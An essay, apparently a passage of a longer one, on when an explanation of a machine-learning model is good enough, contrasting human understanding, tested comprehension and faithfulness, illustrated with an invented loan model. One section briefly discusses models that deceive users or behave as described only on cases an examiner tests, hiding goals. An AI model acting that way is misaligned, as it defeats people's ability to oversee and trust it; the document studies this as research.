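# When an explanation of an AI model is good enough, and whether human understanding can decide it

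## What "good enough" means for an explanation of a model

Interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that tries to explain how trained models work. A model is a program that has learned from examples how to turn an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as a refusal. Many of the most capable models are neural networks, which pass the input through layers of simple arithmetic units joined by numerical weights. A training process, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, and a person cannot tell by looking at them why the model gave one output and not another.

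Researchers have built many methods for recovering such reasons, but every explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Someone therefore has to decide when an explanation is good enough to stop working on it. One view is that the work is done when a person understands. Another is that tests must first show that the explanation matches the model. A third is that the explanation is good enough if it is useful for a task, and a fourth is that no person needs to understand it.

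### Explanations and their recipients

An interpretability method takes a model, often with a sample of inputs, and produces a description of the model. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) covers two common kinds. A proxy model is a simpler model that behaves much like the original. A salience map marks the parts of an input that mattered most to the output.

Researchers disagree about what makes such a product an explanation. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, say an explanation consists of a thing to explain, statements that explain it, and a process that connects them, such as deduction or tracing causes. Their account doesn't mention an audience. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, include one in their definition of interpretability, which is the ability to explain or present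 something in terms a human can understand. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, go further and call explanation an interaction. They argue that what counts as an explanation depends on what the recipient needs, already knows and wants to do.

An invented example shows why the recipient matters. A lender's model refuses half of 1,000 loan applications, and an analyst using an interpretability method reports that it refuses when debt exceeds 40 per cent of income. That explanation might be enough for an applicant who wants to know what to change before applying again, but it would be of very little use to an engineer looking for a fault in the model.

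### Why completeness cannot be the standard

Gilpin and colleagues point out that a complete explanation of a neural network is always available, since one can print every weight and mathematical operation. For ResNet, a popular image classifier, that means about 50 million learned parameters and some ten billion operations to classify a single picture. But according to Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, scientists who know all the parameters of a network still do not understand it, because the interactions among its units are too complex to match with features that people recognise in the data.

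Philosophers disagree about what to call the printout. Erasmus and colleagues hold that it explains the output. They reason that if a conclusion follows from one law, it also follows from twenty laws that jointly entail that one, so added complexity makes an explanation harder to understand but no less an explanation. On their account, interpretation means turning an explanation into a more understandable one. Beisbart and Räz find this distinction between explanation and interpretation rather stipulative. They object that computer scientists usually start with a model they do not understand, rather than an explanation they want to simplify. This disagreement matters little for deciding when to stop, because both sides accept that the full description is available from the start and that people cannot follow it.

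Gilpin and colleagues consider an explanation more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. Greater completeness usually makes an explanation harder to understand, so they recommend judging a method along the whole curve from the most understandable description to the most complete. This is sensible for comparing methods, but an analyst who has to give a loan officer one explanation must still choose a point on that curve.

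Gilpin and colleagues suggest that someone has answered a why-question when it is no longer possible to keep asking why, but with a network that point may never come. Suppose a model refuses an applicant because her debt is 46 per cent of her income. An analyst could ask why debt above 40 per cent matters, and the answer might be that borrowers above that level defaulted more often in the training data. The analyst could then ask why training settled on debt rather than savings, or why the model approved a self-employed applicant whose debt was half his income. Each question is fair and could take a month to investigate. In practice people stop asking because a deadline arrives or because they have what they need, and a stopping rule makes that decision explicit.

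### Satisficing

The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon studied choices in which a person could always keep looking. His 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* uses the sale of a house as an example. The seller sets an acceptable price of $15,000 and treats any offer above it as satisfactory and any offer below it as unsatisfactory. Simon later named this procedure satisficing. His 1978 Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, describes the general form, in which the decision-maker forms an aspiration about how good an alternative to look for and stops searching at the first one that meets it.

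Simon argued that accepting $16,000 can be rational even when somebody might pay $25,000, because the seller may have to accept or refuse each offer before the next arrives.

Economists had their own models of search, in which the searcher takes the cost of searching into account and still optimises. In George Stigler's 1961 model, a person buying a used car keeps searching until the cost of one more search equals its expected return. Simon had also worked out an optimal solution for selling the house. The lowest price the seller should accept on any day is the price he can expect if he refuses that day's offer and chooses well on every later day. Suppose he must sell by Wednesday and gets one offer a day, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000. Wednesday's offer is worth $15,000 on average, so on Tuesday he should refuse anything less. Waiting until Tuesday is therefore worth $16,000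 on average ($18,000 if the highest offer comes that day, $15,000 otherwise), so on Monday he should refuse anything below $16,000.

The calculation is easy because the example gives the seller the odds. Simon noted that a real seller would need nearly complete information about future offers to do it. A seller without that information will start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in.

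*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a review of more than 60 years of research, notes that optimal search also often stops at a fixed threshold, so the two procedures can look identical from outside. The optimiser calculates the threshold from known probabilities and costs, while the satisficer sets it by experience or by what the purpose requires. The review finds that satisficing is typically worse when people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, but often highly effective when nobody can list the outcomes in advance. Explaining a network looks much more like the second case. The analyst with the debt rule does not know what other explanations exist or how likely another month of work is to produce a better one.

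In Simon's account, aspirations rise when good alternatives are plentiful and fall when they are scarce. This is harmless when someone is selling a house, because the seller bears the consequences himself. An analyst who wanted 95 per cent agreement between explanation and model, but settled for 88, has followed the same procedure. However, other people will rely on the explanation, so they need to know that the analyst lowered the standard.

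### The parts of a stopping rule

A stopping rule states what someone must measure, on whom or what, and what level the result must reach before work on an explanation may end. It must also specify the question the explanation should answer and who or what will receive it, and take into account the time and resources that further work would require.

The question comes first because an explanation can answer one question well and another not at all. Hoffman and colleagues list several things users want to know about an AI system, including how it works, why it did not do something else, and what they should do when it is wrong. Doshi-Velez and Kim separate global questions, about general patterns, from local ones, about a specific decision, such as why a particular loan application failed. They say the need for explanation arises when people cannot fully specify what they want from a system.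 For example, a lender may want a fair model but be unable to write down everything that fairness requires, and an explanation gives people a chance to spot unfairness that no metric covers. They think no explanation is necessary when errors have no serious consequences or when long use has validated the system, and they give postal code sorting as an example.

Whether an explanation is good enough depends partly on the knowledge and patience of the person receiving it. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that a clinician at a bedside has to grasp an explanation quickly, whereas a scientist or someone investigating discrimination may be willing to spend hours on it.

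The measure and the threshold let a second person check whether an explanation is "good enough". There may be several of each. Simon allowed for goals that share no common scale, as when someone compares jobs by salary and by climate. If V₁, V₂ and so on are the scores on the separate goals, and k₁, k₂ and so on are the minimum levels, an option is satisfactory only when Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every i. This rule does not require deciding how much salary a better climate is worth, but it is strict, because a high score on one measure cannot make up for a failure on another.

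Simon counted among the advantages of satisficing that the searcher doesn't have to estimate the time and resources needed to get more information. These still affect how high to set the threshold and what happens if nothing reaches it. In the version of Simon's model that Artinger and colleagues describe, a searcher who finds nothing acceptable within a fixed period changes the threshold, called the aspiration level, and resumes searching. Someone who can't find an acceptable explanation of an AI model can also stop using the AI model.

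### What there is to measure

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other, and Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a system whose explanations could easily be plausible but unfaithful. One model chooses actions, and a second model, trained to imitate explanations that human players gave, explains those choices in words. That training does not tie the words to the first model's actual reasons. Lipton warns that developers who tune explanations to please people may optimise for misleading ones, deliberately or not. Gilpin and colleagues call it fundamentally unethical to offer a simplified description to raise trust when users cannot understand its limits.

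Felt understanding is the recipient's sense, or report, of having understood. Hoffman and colleagues measure it as "explanation satisfaction", using a questionnaire that includes items on whether the explanation is satisfying and seems complete. It is close to plausibility but not identical, since a person can find an expert's account convincing while knowing that she did not follow it.

Tested comprehension is the understanding a recipient can demonstrate on new cases. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose two such tests. In forward simulation, people receive an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, even when that output is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different one. The success rate in forward simulation is one way to measure simulatability, which is how well a person can predict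 the model's outputs with the help of the explanation. Lipton uses the word more strictly, only for a model so simple that a person could work through every step of its calculation in reasonable time.

An explanation can predict a model's behaviour well and still be wrong about how the model works. Milton Friedman argued that a theory is realistic enough if it predicts well enough for the purpose in hand. Economists used this argument to defend a theory of the firm that fitted the aggregate figures but failed on individual decisions. Simon complained that his fellow economists assumed businessmen maximise, yet settled for a good-enough theory themselves. He wanted them to look at the individual decisions, since they had the means to observe them. A rule that matches a model's decisions on average should likewise be checked against individual decisions.

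### Where to measure it

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how close they come to real use. In an application-grounded evaluation, real people do the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the explanation's help, or students use a system that gives homework hints and then sit a test. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such experiments to measure the explanation against a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by a human would have helped. A human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that lay volunteers can replace expensive experts. The volunteers might choose the better of two explanations, or do forward simulation. A functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. It scores a formal property, such as how few features a model uses, as a proxy for quality, on the assumption that earlier experiments with people have validated that property.

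The less demanding evaluations are only as good as their connection to the most demanding one. To establish that connection, Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large grid with real tasks as rows and methods as columns, where each cell records how well a method served a task. Researchers could then look for the features that predict success, though Doshi-Velez and Kim conceded that filling the cells would take a lot of resources. Four years later, the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) found that researchers who study language models rarely ran application-grounded evaluations, because they take so long and each covers only one application.

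The survey also uses "functionally-grounded" differently, to mean checking an explanation's faithfulness, or how well it reflects the model. In the 2017 paper, the standard example of a proxy is sparsity, a kind of simplicity. An explanation could be sparse but very unfaithful, so a reader who knows only that a method did well in functionally-grounded tests can't tell which property was tested.

The word "interpretability" has the same problem on a larger scale. Lipton found researchers using it for several aims: trust in the model, clues about causes, transfer to new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fair decisions. An explanation may serve one of these aims and fail another. He cites a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma, presumably because doctors had treated them more aggressively. Someone forecasting deaths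 under current treatment can accept this pattern. Someone using the model to decide who gets treatment has to know about it, because those decisions would take away the care that kept the asthma patients' risk low. Lipton concludes that any claim about interpretability should fix a definition, and that anyone who offers an explanation after the fact should state its objective and show evidence of meeting it. A stopping rule does this by specifying a question and a measure.

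### The loan example, measured

The fictitious lender now tests the debt rule in every way it can. The rule's prediction differs from the model's decision on 60 of the 1,000 applications, including 45 of the 100 from self-employed applicants. Loan officers read the rule, rate their own understanding, predict the model's decisions on new applications, and search a batch of refusals for 40 wrongful ones, where the applicant should have had the loan.

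| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement between rule and model, all applicants | 940 of 1,000 |
| Agreement, self-employed applicants | 55 of 100 |
| Agreement, all other applicants | 885 of 900 |
| Officers' rating of their own understanding | 6 out of 7 |
| New decisions that officers predict correctly | 90 per cent with the rule, 70 per cent without |
| Wrongful refusals that officers find | 12 of 40 with the rule, 12 of 40 without |

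A lender that requires a rating of at least 5 would accept the explanation at this point, as would one that requires 85 per cent correct predictions. The gain of 20 points suggests that the officers learned something about the model. They also have little more to learn from the rule, since someone who applied it perfectly would score 94 per cent on applications like the original thousand.

The explanation does less well when judged by its agreement with the model's outputs. Overall agreement would pass a threshold of 90 per cent but fail one of 95. For the self-employed, agreement is 55 per cent, barely better than tossing a coin. This barely shows in the overall figure because they are only a tenth of the applicants. Agreement on outputs also does not prove that the model uses the ratio of debt to income, since the model might rely on something correlated with that ratio.

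The rule makes no difference to how well officers find wrongful refusals. Simon's condition is that every threshold must be met, so a lender that required equal accuracy across groups, or any improvement in finding wrongful refusals, would have to keep the analyst at work, though it is less clear what she should work on. Extending the rule to cover the self-employed would raise its agreement with the model, but officers would still learn from it only whom the model refuses. To find the wrongful refusals, they need to know which of those people should have been given loans, and that may require an explanation that answers a different question.

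## The view that the job ends when a person understands

On this view, an explanation is good enough once the person who asked for it understands. The weak form requires only that people feel they understand, so the analyst in the loan example could stop when the officers rate their understanding at 6 out of 7. The strong form also requires them to demonstrate their understanding on a test, for instance by predicting the model's decisions on new applications.

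Few writers defend the weak form outright. Most who make understanding the goal also want the explanation to be reasonably accurate, but they still argue for judging it by its effect on the recipient. They say that explaining means answering someone's question, that a network's weights already describe it completely, that useful science leaves things out, and that people and machines have different concepts.

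### Answering someone's question

A bank refuses someone a loan and tells her that the algorithm returned a "no". Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, accept that this may be a reason for the refusal. But they compare it to telling a child who wants a second piece of candy "Because I said so", and say it isn't an explanation because it gives the applicant no insight into how the bank reached its decision.

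The philosopher Robert Nozick treated explanation as a relation between truths that holds whether or not anyone knows about it. Besold and Uckelman object that this leaves out the person asking. Someone who asks why a car is red could be told that it reflects light with a wavelength of about 625 to 740 nanometres, or that the dealer had only red cars when the owner bought it. The first answer would suit a physics lesson, and the second would suit a friend who knows that the owner usually prefers other colours. Both can be true, so truth alone doesn't settle which one explains. On Besold and Uckelman's account, a reason becomes an explanation when it is relevant to the asker's purpose, lets her act in a more informed way and is at least approximately true.

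If an explanation depends on what the asker knows and wants, she seems to be the person who should decide when it is finished. Besold and Uckelman even say that no one can determine whether something is an explanation for someone else, because what each person knows is private. This would support the weak form, but they don't adopt it. They set four conditions for an effective explanation from an AI system:

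- Communicative effectiveness: users understand the explanation and its consequences well enough to deal with the system better afterwards.
- Accuracy sufficiency: the explanation is accurate enough for the system, the user and the context.
- Truth sufficiency: the explanation is true enough, though it may simplify, as a doctor does when she spares a patient worrying but irrelevant details.
- Epistemic satisfaction: the user has the impression that her search for an explanation has succeeded.

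Each condition is necessary, and together they are sufficient. Epistemic satisfaction is the feeling of understanding, so an accurate and useful explanation still fails if the recipient remains dissatisfied. The other conditions rule out false explanations that merely satisfy the recipient. Besold and Uckelman do not set a threshold for any condition, and they leave aside how much truth an explanation needs. An analyst would have to set the thresholds herself before she could use the list to decide when an explanation is good enough.

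In *A Dialogue System Specification for Explanation* (2011), the argumentation scholar Douglas Walton described explanation as a dialogue that transfers understanding from one party to another. One person asks about something she does not understand, the other offers explanations, and she can ask further questions about them. When she says that she understands, the explainer can test her with questions that someone who understood could answer. If she fails, they go back to explaining. Walton's model is closer to the strong form than to the weak one, because the test, rather than her own report, decides whether the explanation has succeeded.

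### The weights are already complete

A printout of a network's weights is complete, but people who read it still don't understand the network. People who hold this view conclude that an explanation is good enough only if a person understands it.

Erasmus and colleagues count even the full description of a model as an explanation. Their example is an 18-layer medical network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms. To explain why the network gave an image a certain grade, they would list the weights on all its nodes, the connections between them, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network picks the most probable grade. The grade can be deduced from this list. But they hold that understanding also requires a suitable relation between the explanation and the person who has it. A person can therefore explain something that she does not understand, and interpretation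 is meant to help her understand it.

In *Axe the X in XAI*, the philosopher Andrés Páez denies that the list explains anything. He points out that the kind of explanation Erasmus and colleagues have in mind deduces a fact from general laws, whereas the weights are particular facts about one custom-made device. He also argues that nobody can verify which weights produced an output, since many different settings of a network's weights can predict equally well. This objection seems mistaken for a model whose developer has the file of weights. The training data may not single out one setting, but the developer can read the setting in use. His objection about laws is stronger, but it concerns what to call the list, and he agrees with Erasmus and colleagues that what people lack is understanding.

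In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) of Google DeepMind extend the argument to more organised descriptions. They doubt that a map of every feature and circuit in a model, meant to explain all its decisions, could keep up with ever larger models. Even if it could, they think it would not be enough. They compare it with the map of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which charts every connection but has not given biologists a meaningful understanding of how the system works.

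None of this shows that understanding is enough to make an explanation good, because a person can fully understand a short explanation that is wrong. Anyone who thinks the job ends at understanding therefore needs to say how much an explanation may differ from what the model does.

### Useful science leaves things out

Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, proposes making understanding, rather than explanation, the goal of the field. Philosophers traditionally require both an explanation and the thing it explains to be true. Páez thinks nobody can meet that requirement for an opaque model, but that people can reach understanding in other ways, including through examples, diagrams and simplified models. A subway map is easier to use because it distorts the distances between stations and the positions of the tunnels, but it must still have the right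 lines, stations and intersections. An engineer who uses Newton's physics to investigate a collapsed bridge also relies on a theory that is strictly false, yet it would be odd to say that she could never understand why the bridge fell.

Páez borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's phrase "true enough" for such representations. Whether one is true enough depends on its purpose, and a model that fails only in cases nobody cares about may be acceptable. He says a simplified model of an AI system must fit the original adequately, come with sufficient information about its limitations, and take a form its intended users can understand. He also warns that simplified models can give "false assurances of comprehensibility". His position therefore differs from the weak form, even though he makes understanding the goal.

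In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) uses the same comparison with science to defend explanation methods that many researchers distrust. One is LIME, which builds a simple equation to approximate a complex model in a limited range of cases. Applied to the loan model, LIME would make small changes to an applicant's debt, savings and other details, record the model's decisions, and fit an equation that gives each detail a weight. The weights are supposed to show which details mattered most in the refusal of her loan.

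Critics call the results rationalisations because the equation does a different calculation from the AI model and sometimes predicts a different decision. Fleisher replies that idealised scientific models also misrepresent their targets, but scientists still gain genuine understanding from them. In his view, an explanation can produce adequate understanding without agreeing perfectly with the AI model or doing a similar calculation.

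This reply rebuts the claim that an inexact explanation can never give understanding, but it does not show that a particular LIME equation gives it, since scientists also use bad idealisations. Páez accepts inexact models but is less favourable to methods like LIME, which vary the inputs and record the outputs without examining the computation in between. He says they give only a functional understanding, in which a person appreciates what the system does without grasping how its parts depend on one another. Someone with that kind of understanding has little basis for predicting what happens when the applicants change. He thinks relying on it is like trusting an oracle.

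Hewitt and colleagues argue for abstraction by starting with the most detailed account of a model. Someone who wants that account must decide whether to stop at the model's layers, its individual units, the code, the silicon or the atoms in the silicon, and the atoms are presumably more detail than anyone wants. But an explanation can also be too broad. They give the example that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, will give up material for a better position. This is interesting but too general to help people control or trust the program. Hewitt and colleagues think human language is a good guide to the right level of detail between these extremes.

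### Concepts that people do not have

Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that a model does not use the same concepts as its users. If it did, an analyst could choose a level of detail and describe the model in ordinary words. The researchers picture human concepts (H) and machine concepts (M) as two overlapping sets, each containing concepts the other lacks. Even where the sets seem to overlap, they expect careful inspection to reveal differences, for example that a model's notion of high-quality code is not quite the same as a programmer's.

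Their example of a concept outside H is from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game surprised expert players. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the program had recognised a general pattern that people had not thought of and still have not worked out. If so, neither an accurate list of the program's calculations nor a description in existing Go terms would help people understand it. They conclude that interpretability is a communication problem, in which people must learn machine concepts and convey their own to machines.

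One objection is that better models will come to share our concepts without any effort on our part, since models have already become much better at human tasks. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap between human and machine concepts may have narrowed while machines were catching up, but will probably widen again once machines exceed human ability. Another objection is that existing words are enough, because we can always describe a new concept at length. Hewitt and colleagues grant that this may be possible, but argue that without the word "house", we would have to describe one every time, which would be slow, and we couldn't form words such as "houseboat".

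Their proposal is to coin new words, or neologisms. A language model represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The method adds a new word w with its own embedding, E_w, and keeps everything else in the model fixed. The training data consist of prompts x that contain the new word, each with a preferred response y_c and a rejected response y_r. Training then looks for the embedding that minimises the average loss,

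min over E_w of 𝔼[L(x, y_c, y_r)],

where the loss L is lower when the model favours the preferred responses. The word comes to mean whatever distinguishes the preferred responses from the rejected ones.

In one experiment, Hewitt and colleagues tried to capture in a new word what Gemma, a language model from Google, treats as a good answer. Gemma wrote several responses to each instruction and scored them. The researchers labeled the highest-scoring response preferred and the lowest rejected. They then asked Gemma for answers that were extremely "good" in the new word's sense, and for answers that were extremely not good in that sense. Gemma's average scores for the two groups were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5. The gap is small, partly because Gemma gives nearly everything a 4. A tiramisu recipe written with the new word was effusive and used rich language, which gives a reader some idea of what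 Gemma scores highly. But the experiment did not test whether a reader could learn to predict Gemma's scores.

In a follow-up study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked models to describe their new words in English. To check a description, they put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether the model's behaviour changed in the same way, a method they call plug-in evaluation. Across seven simple concepts, such as short answers and flattery, the new words produced on average 92 per cent of the change in behaviour that the training examples showed, and the longer descriptions produced 83 per cent. Results varied, and a description of a word that made Gemma overuse "like" produced only 32 per cent.

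One result suggests that a description can work on a model even if people would not understand it. Researchers trained a new word to produce single-sentence answers, then asked Gemma for synonyms. One was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's responses from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median length for a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. English speakers do not use "lack" to mean "brief", so the word would tell an ordinary reader almost nothing about its effect on the models. The researchers call it a machine-only synonym.

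A successful new word does not show that the explanation is faithful, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim say that neologisms do not solve this problem. Ayonrinde (2025), in *Position*, also describes interpretability as communication, but requires a good explanation to be faithful to the model as well as understandable to the person interpreting it and effectively communicated. Ayonrinde thinks that mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internal workings, has concentrated on faithfulness and neglected the reader. Ayonrinde proposes using the model's own representations to teach people new concepts, either before they receive an explanation or through a Socratic exchange. On this account, the analyst's job is not finished just because the officers understand her or just because her rule matches the model.

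### Teaching grandmasters with AlphaZero

The best-known attempt to teach people a machine's concepts used chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that strong human players did not already have.

They represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. They searched for directions that separated the activity along AlphaZero's preferred line of play from the activity along inferior lines. They found many candidates and kept only those that were both teachable and novel. A concept was teachable if another AI system, after training on positions that illustrated it, got better at choosing AlphaZero's moves in new positions of the same kind. It was novel if activity from AlphaZero's own games captured it better than activity from human games did.

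Four grandmasters then took part. Hewitt and colleagues note that each had won a world championship in open classical, open blitz or women's classical chess. The players first tried puzzles that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles built on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set.

The study tested comprehension in a demanding way, because the players had to apply a concept to positions they had not seen and choose the same moves as AlphaZero. It also suggests that a person can learn a machine concept without having a word for it, since the lessons consisted of positions and moves. But four players are a very small sample, and all of them had the lessons, so there was no untaught group for comparison. Some of the improvement may have come from practice with unusual puzzles, or from a general sense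 that AlphaZero tends to choose surprising moves. The study makes it plausible that experts can learn such concepts, but it does not show how much they learned or whether less skilled players could do the same.

### Learning through conversation

A person can ask a language model questions, which the grandmasters could not do with AlphaZero. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) want to use this ability to explain the model itself. They contrast their approach with "inspective" methods, which examine the model's internal parts. They also go further than most in treating understanding as a goal in itself, writing that their approach "inherently values the process of enhancing human understanding itself".

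Agentic interpretability has three parts. The AI offers help without waiting for exactly the right question, the explanation takes place over several turns, and each side forms a mental model of the other. The AI's mental model of the user covers what she knows and where she is confused. It may be implicit, as when the AI allows for her having said earlier that she knows nothing about gravitational waves, or it may be an explicit record of what she has understood. The user's mental model of the AI is how she expects it to behave. If the lender's model could hold a conversation, and an officer kept expecting it to refuse self-employed applicants with high debts, it could offer her examples of such applicants whom it had approved.

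Kim and colleagues say that directly evaluating these mental models is impossible, so they propose measuring what a person can do. Let x be an input and y the model's output. A concept function f assigns a value c to each pair:

f(x, y) = c.

The concept can be familiar, such as whether the model refuses a request, or strange, such as a chess strategy no human has used. After the conversation, the person sees a new x, sometimes with y, and gives her estimate, ĉ. The examiner compares it with the true value c, and the share of correct estimates over many new cases measures her comprehension. For the loan officers, x is an application, y is the model's decision, and c might be "refused" or "approved". In this test, the officers would see only x, because y would reveal c.

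The test requires a way to look up c. Where there is none, Kim and colleagues would measure success at a further task, such as whether a chess player's rating rises. If people instead want to change the model, Kim and colleagues say the conversation should help them turn the model M into a new model M′, so that f(x, M′(x)) is better on average than f(x, M(x)) without too many other changes. They acknowledge that this might measure only model improvement, which people can also achieve without interpretability.

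One worry is that a model may be unable to explain accurately why it behaves as it does. Kim and colleagues accept this and compare models with native speakers, who speak fluently but often cannot state the rules of grammar. Their test partly guards against the problem, because the examiner compares the person's estimates with the concept's true value rather than with the model's explanation. If the model gives an officer a false explanation of when it refuses people, she will make wrong predictions in the cases where that explanation differs from its actual decisions.

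Conversations are also difficult to evaluate. Each user's replies change what the model says next, so two people rarely receive the same explanation, and experiments are hard to repeat. Kim and colleagues suggest using other language models as stand-ins for the human during development. This would be quick and cheap, but success with a stand-in is only indirect evidence that a person would understand. A conversation also leaves nothing obvious for other researchers to inspect, so Kim and colleagues recommend asking the model for a summary report at the end.

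Their largest concession is that agentic interpretability may not be the right tool if a model successfully deceives its users, because it can miss important behaviour. In 2025 they judged that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deceptive behaviour, and they saw this as a window in which people could catch up. Testing the person would not necessarily help, because a model could behave as it had described in every case the examiner chose and differently in other cases. Kim and colleagues therefore consider inspective methods a better fit for high-stakes work, such as checking a model for hidden goals.

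They do suggest one way to combine the approaches, which they call "open-model surgery". Researchers would talk to a model while switching off or amplifying parts of it, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with what the researchers saw inside it. The proposal is untested, and adopting it means giving up the idea that conversation alone is enough.

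### From felt understanding to tested comprehension

Researchers sometimes judge an explanation by their own sense of insight. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied its model Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features inside the model appear to influence one another and the output on a single prompt. They reported that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they drew their published case studies from these successes.

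The researchers used their sense of understanding to decide which graphs were worth pursuing, then used interventions to get a reason to believe one. For a prompt that asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph suggested that the model first identified Texas and then its capital, Austin. The researchers replaced, in the original model, the activity that seemed to represent Texas with activity representing California. The model answered "Sacramento", as one would expect from the graph. The figure of a quarter therefore measures how often the method satisfied its own developers, and does not directly measure how many of the graphs were right.

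In *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test*, Tae Wan Kim (2018) argues that satisfaction is too weak a criterion for explanations meant for users. If the aim were only to make more doctors trust an AI's diagnoses, a developer could offer them a "hypnotizing explanation". He also describes a climate scientist who tells her young son that greenhouse gases have made the planet warmer. The boy may say that he understands, but he can only repeat her words. He needs to grasp how the gases cause warming, and his mother can check this by asking what would have happened if their concentrations had not risen.

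Kim's grasp-ability test has three conditions. The recipient must be able to answer relevant questions about what would happen if things were different, the explanation must be reasonably accurate about the AI's workings, and the recipient must not get the answers right by luck. In his example, a black applicant accuses a bank of racial discrimination after its mortgage system rejects him, and the bank's representative tests the system with ten equally qualified fake applications. The system accepts all five from white applicants and two of the five from black applicants. The bank finds that the system has linked African American names with postal codes where poverty is high, and gives this explanation to the applicant. He must then say whether a name that sounded more white would have raised or lowered his chances.

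Someone who guesses will answer that question correctly half the time. With five independent questions of the same kind, the chance of guessing them all correctly is 1 in 32, so Kim recommends using several questions or variations. He also suggests that regulators could set a minimum score for each field, though he accepts that the cut-off would be a convention, like the 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

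Páez likewise treats understanding as success in using what one knows. An observer can check this without guessing at anyone's inner state, which is the strong form's main advantage. Its defenders can also answer the charge that it ignores accuracy, because an explanation that misdescribes the model's behaviour will usually lead people to predict it badly. Kim nonetheless lists accuracy as a separate condition. A test of predictions can only catch errors that affect the answers to its questions, so an explanation could help people predict refusals well while giving the wrong cause.

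### Stopping in the loan example

Under both forms of the view, the analyst could stop, because the officers gave a high rating and predicted new decisions successfully. But she could not tell from the rating that the debt rule makes many errors on self-employed applicants. Experiments are needed to determine whether such ratings generally go with better predictions.

The officers' score for predictions is more informative, but it depends on the mix of applicants in the test. Suppose that half of them were self-employed instead of a tenth. Someone who applied the rule perfectly would predict the model's decision correctly for 55 per cent of the self-employed and 98 per cent of the others, and score about 77 per cent overall. The same officers with the same explanation would probably miss a threshold of 85 per cent. The lender could require a minimum score for each group, or the analyst could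 follow Páez's advice and tell the officers where the rule is unreliable. If she limits the rule to people who are not self-employed, it covers 900 of the 1,000 applicants and matches the model on 885 of those.

The result also depends on which concept c the lender tests, because the rule helps officers predict refusals but not find the wrongful ones. By Besold and Uckelman's conditions, the rule satisfies the officers but arguably fails on communicative effectiveness if the lender wanted them to get better at finding wrongful refusals.

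Besold and Uckelman recall a standard that the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed in 1988 for what he called ultra-strong machine learning. A system meets it when its explanations make users perform better than they would by studying only the training data. To apply it here, the lender would give a comparison group of officers the past loan records that the model learned from, instead of the rule, and enough time to look for patterns in them. If those officers also predicted 90 per cent of new decisions, rather than the 70 per cent that the earlier group scored without the rule, the rule might still save time, but it would not have given anyone a better understanding of the model than the records did.

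## The view that the explanation must first be shown to match the model

The loan officers learned something from the debt rule, but nobody could tell from their ratings or test scores whether the model compares debt with income. Many interpretability researchers think someone has to check this before anyone's understanding counts. The main reason, given by Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, is that a false but convincing explanation leads to unsupported confidence in a model. An officer with no explanation knows that she does not understand the model, and may treat its decisions with care. An officer who has thoroughly understood a false explanation sees less reason to be careful, though she is no better informed.

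On this view, human comprehension still matters, but it is checked second. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe the aim of mechanistic interpretability as intelligible algorithms that are "faithful simplifications" of a model. A printout of the weights is faithful but does not simplify the model. The analyst therefore has to show that a simpler account matches the model, and then see whether people understand it.

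Madsen and colleagues warn that researchers have often taken faithfulness for granted, even for models designed to be explainable. Some older language models computed attention weights, which set how much each position in a sentence contributed to the next step. Another part of the network had already mixed information between positions, so a large weight at one word's position did not show that the word itself was important, even though the weights looked like a list of the words that mattered.

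### Matching outputs and matching steps

An explanation can match what a model does without matching how it does it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the first kind of match behavioural faithfulness and the second explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is explanatorily faithful, over some set of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for every layer closely match the model's actual activity there. Without this match, they say, an explanation may be a just-so story that gives only the illusion of understanding.

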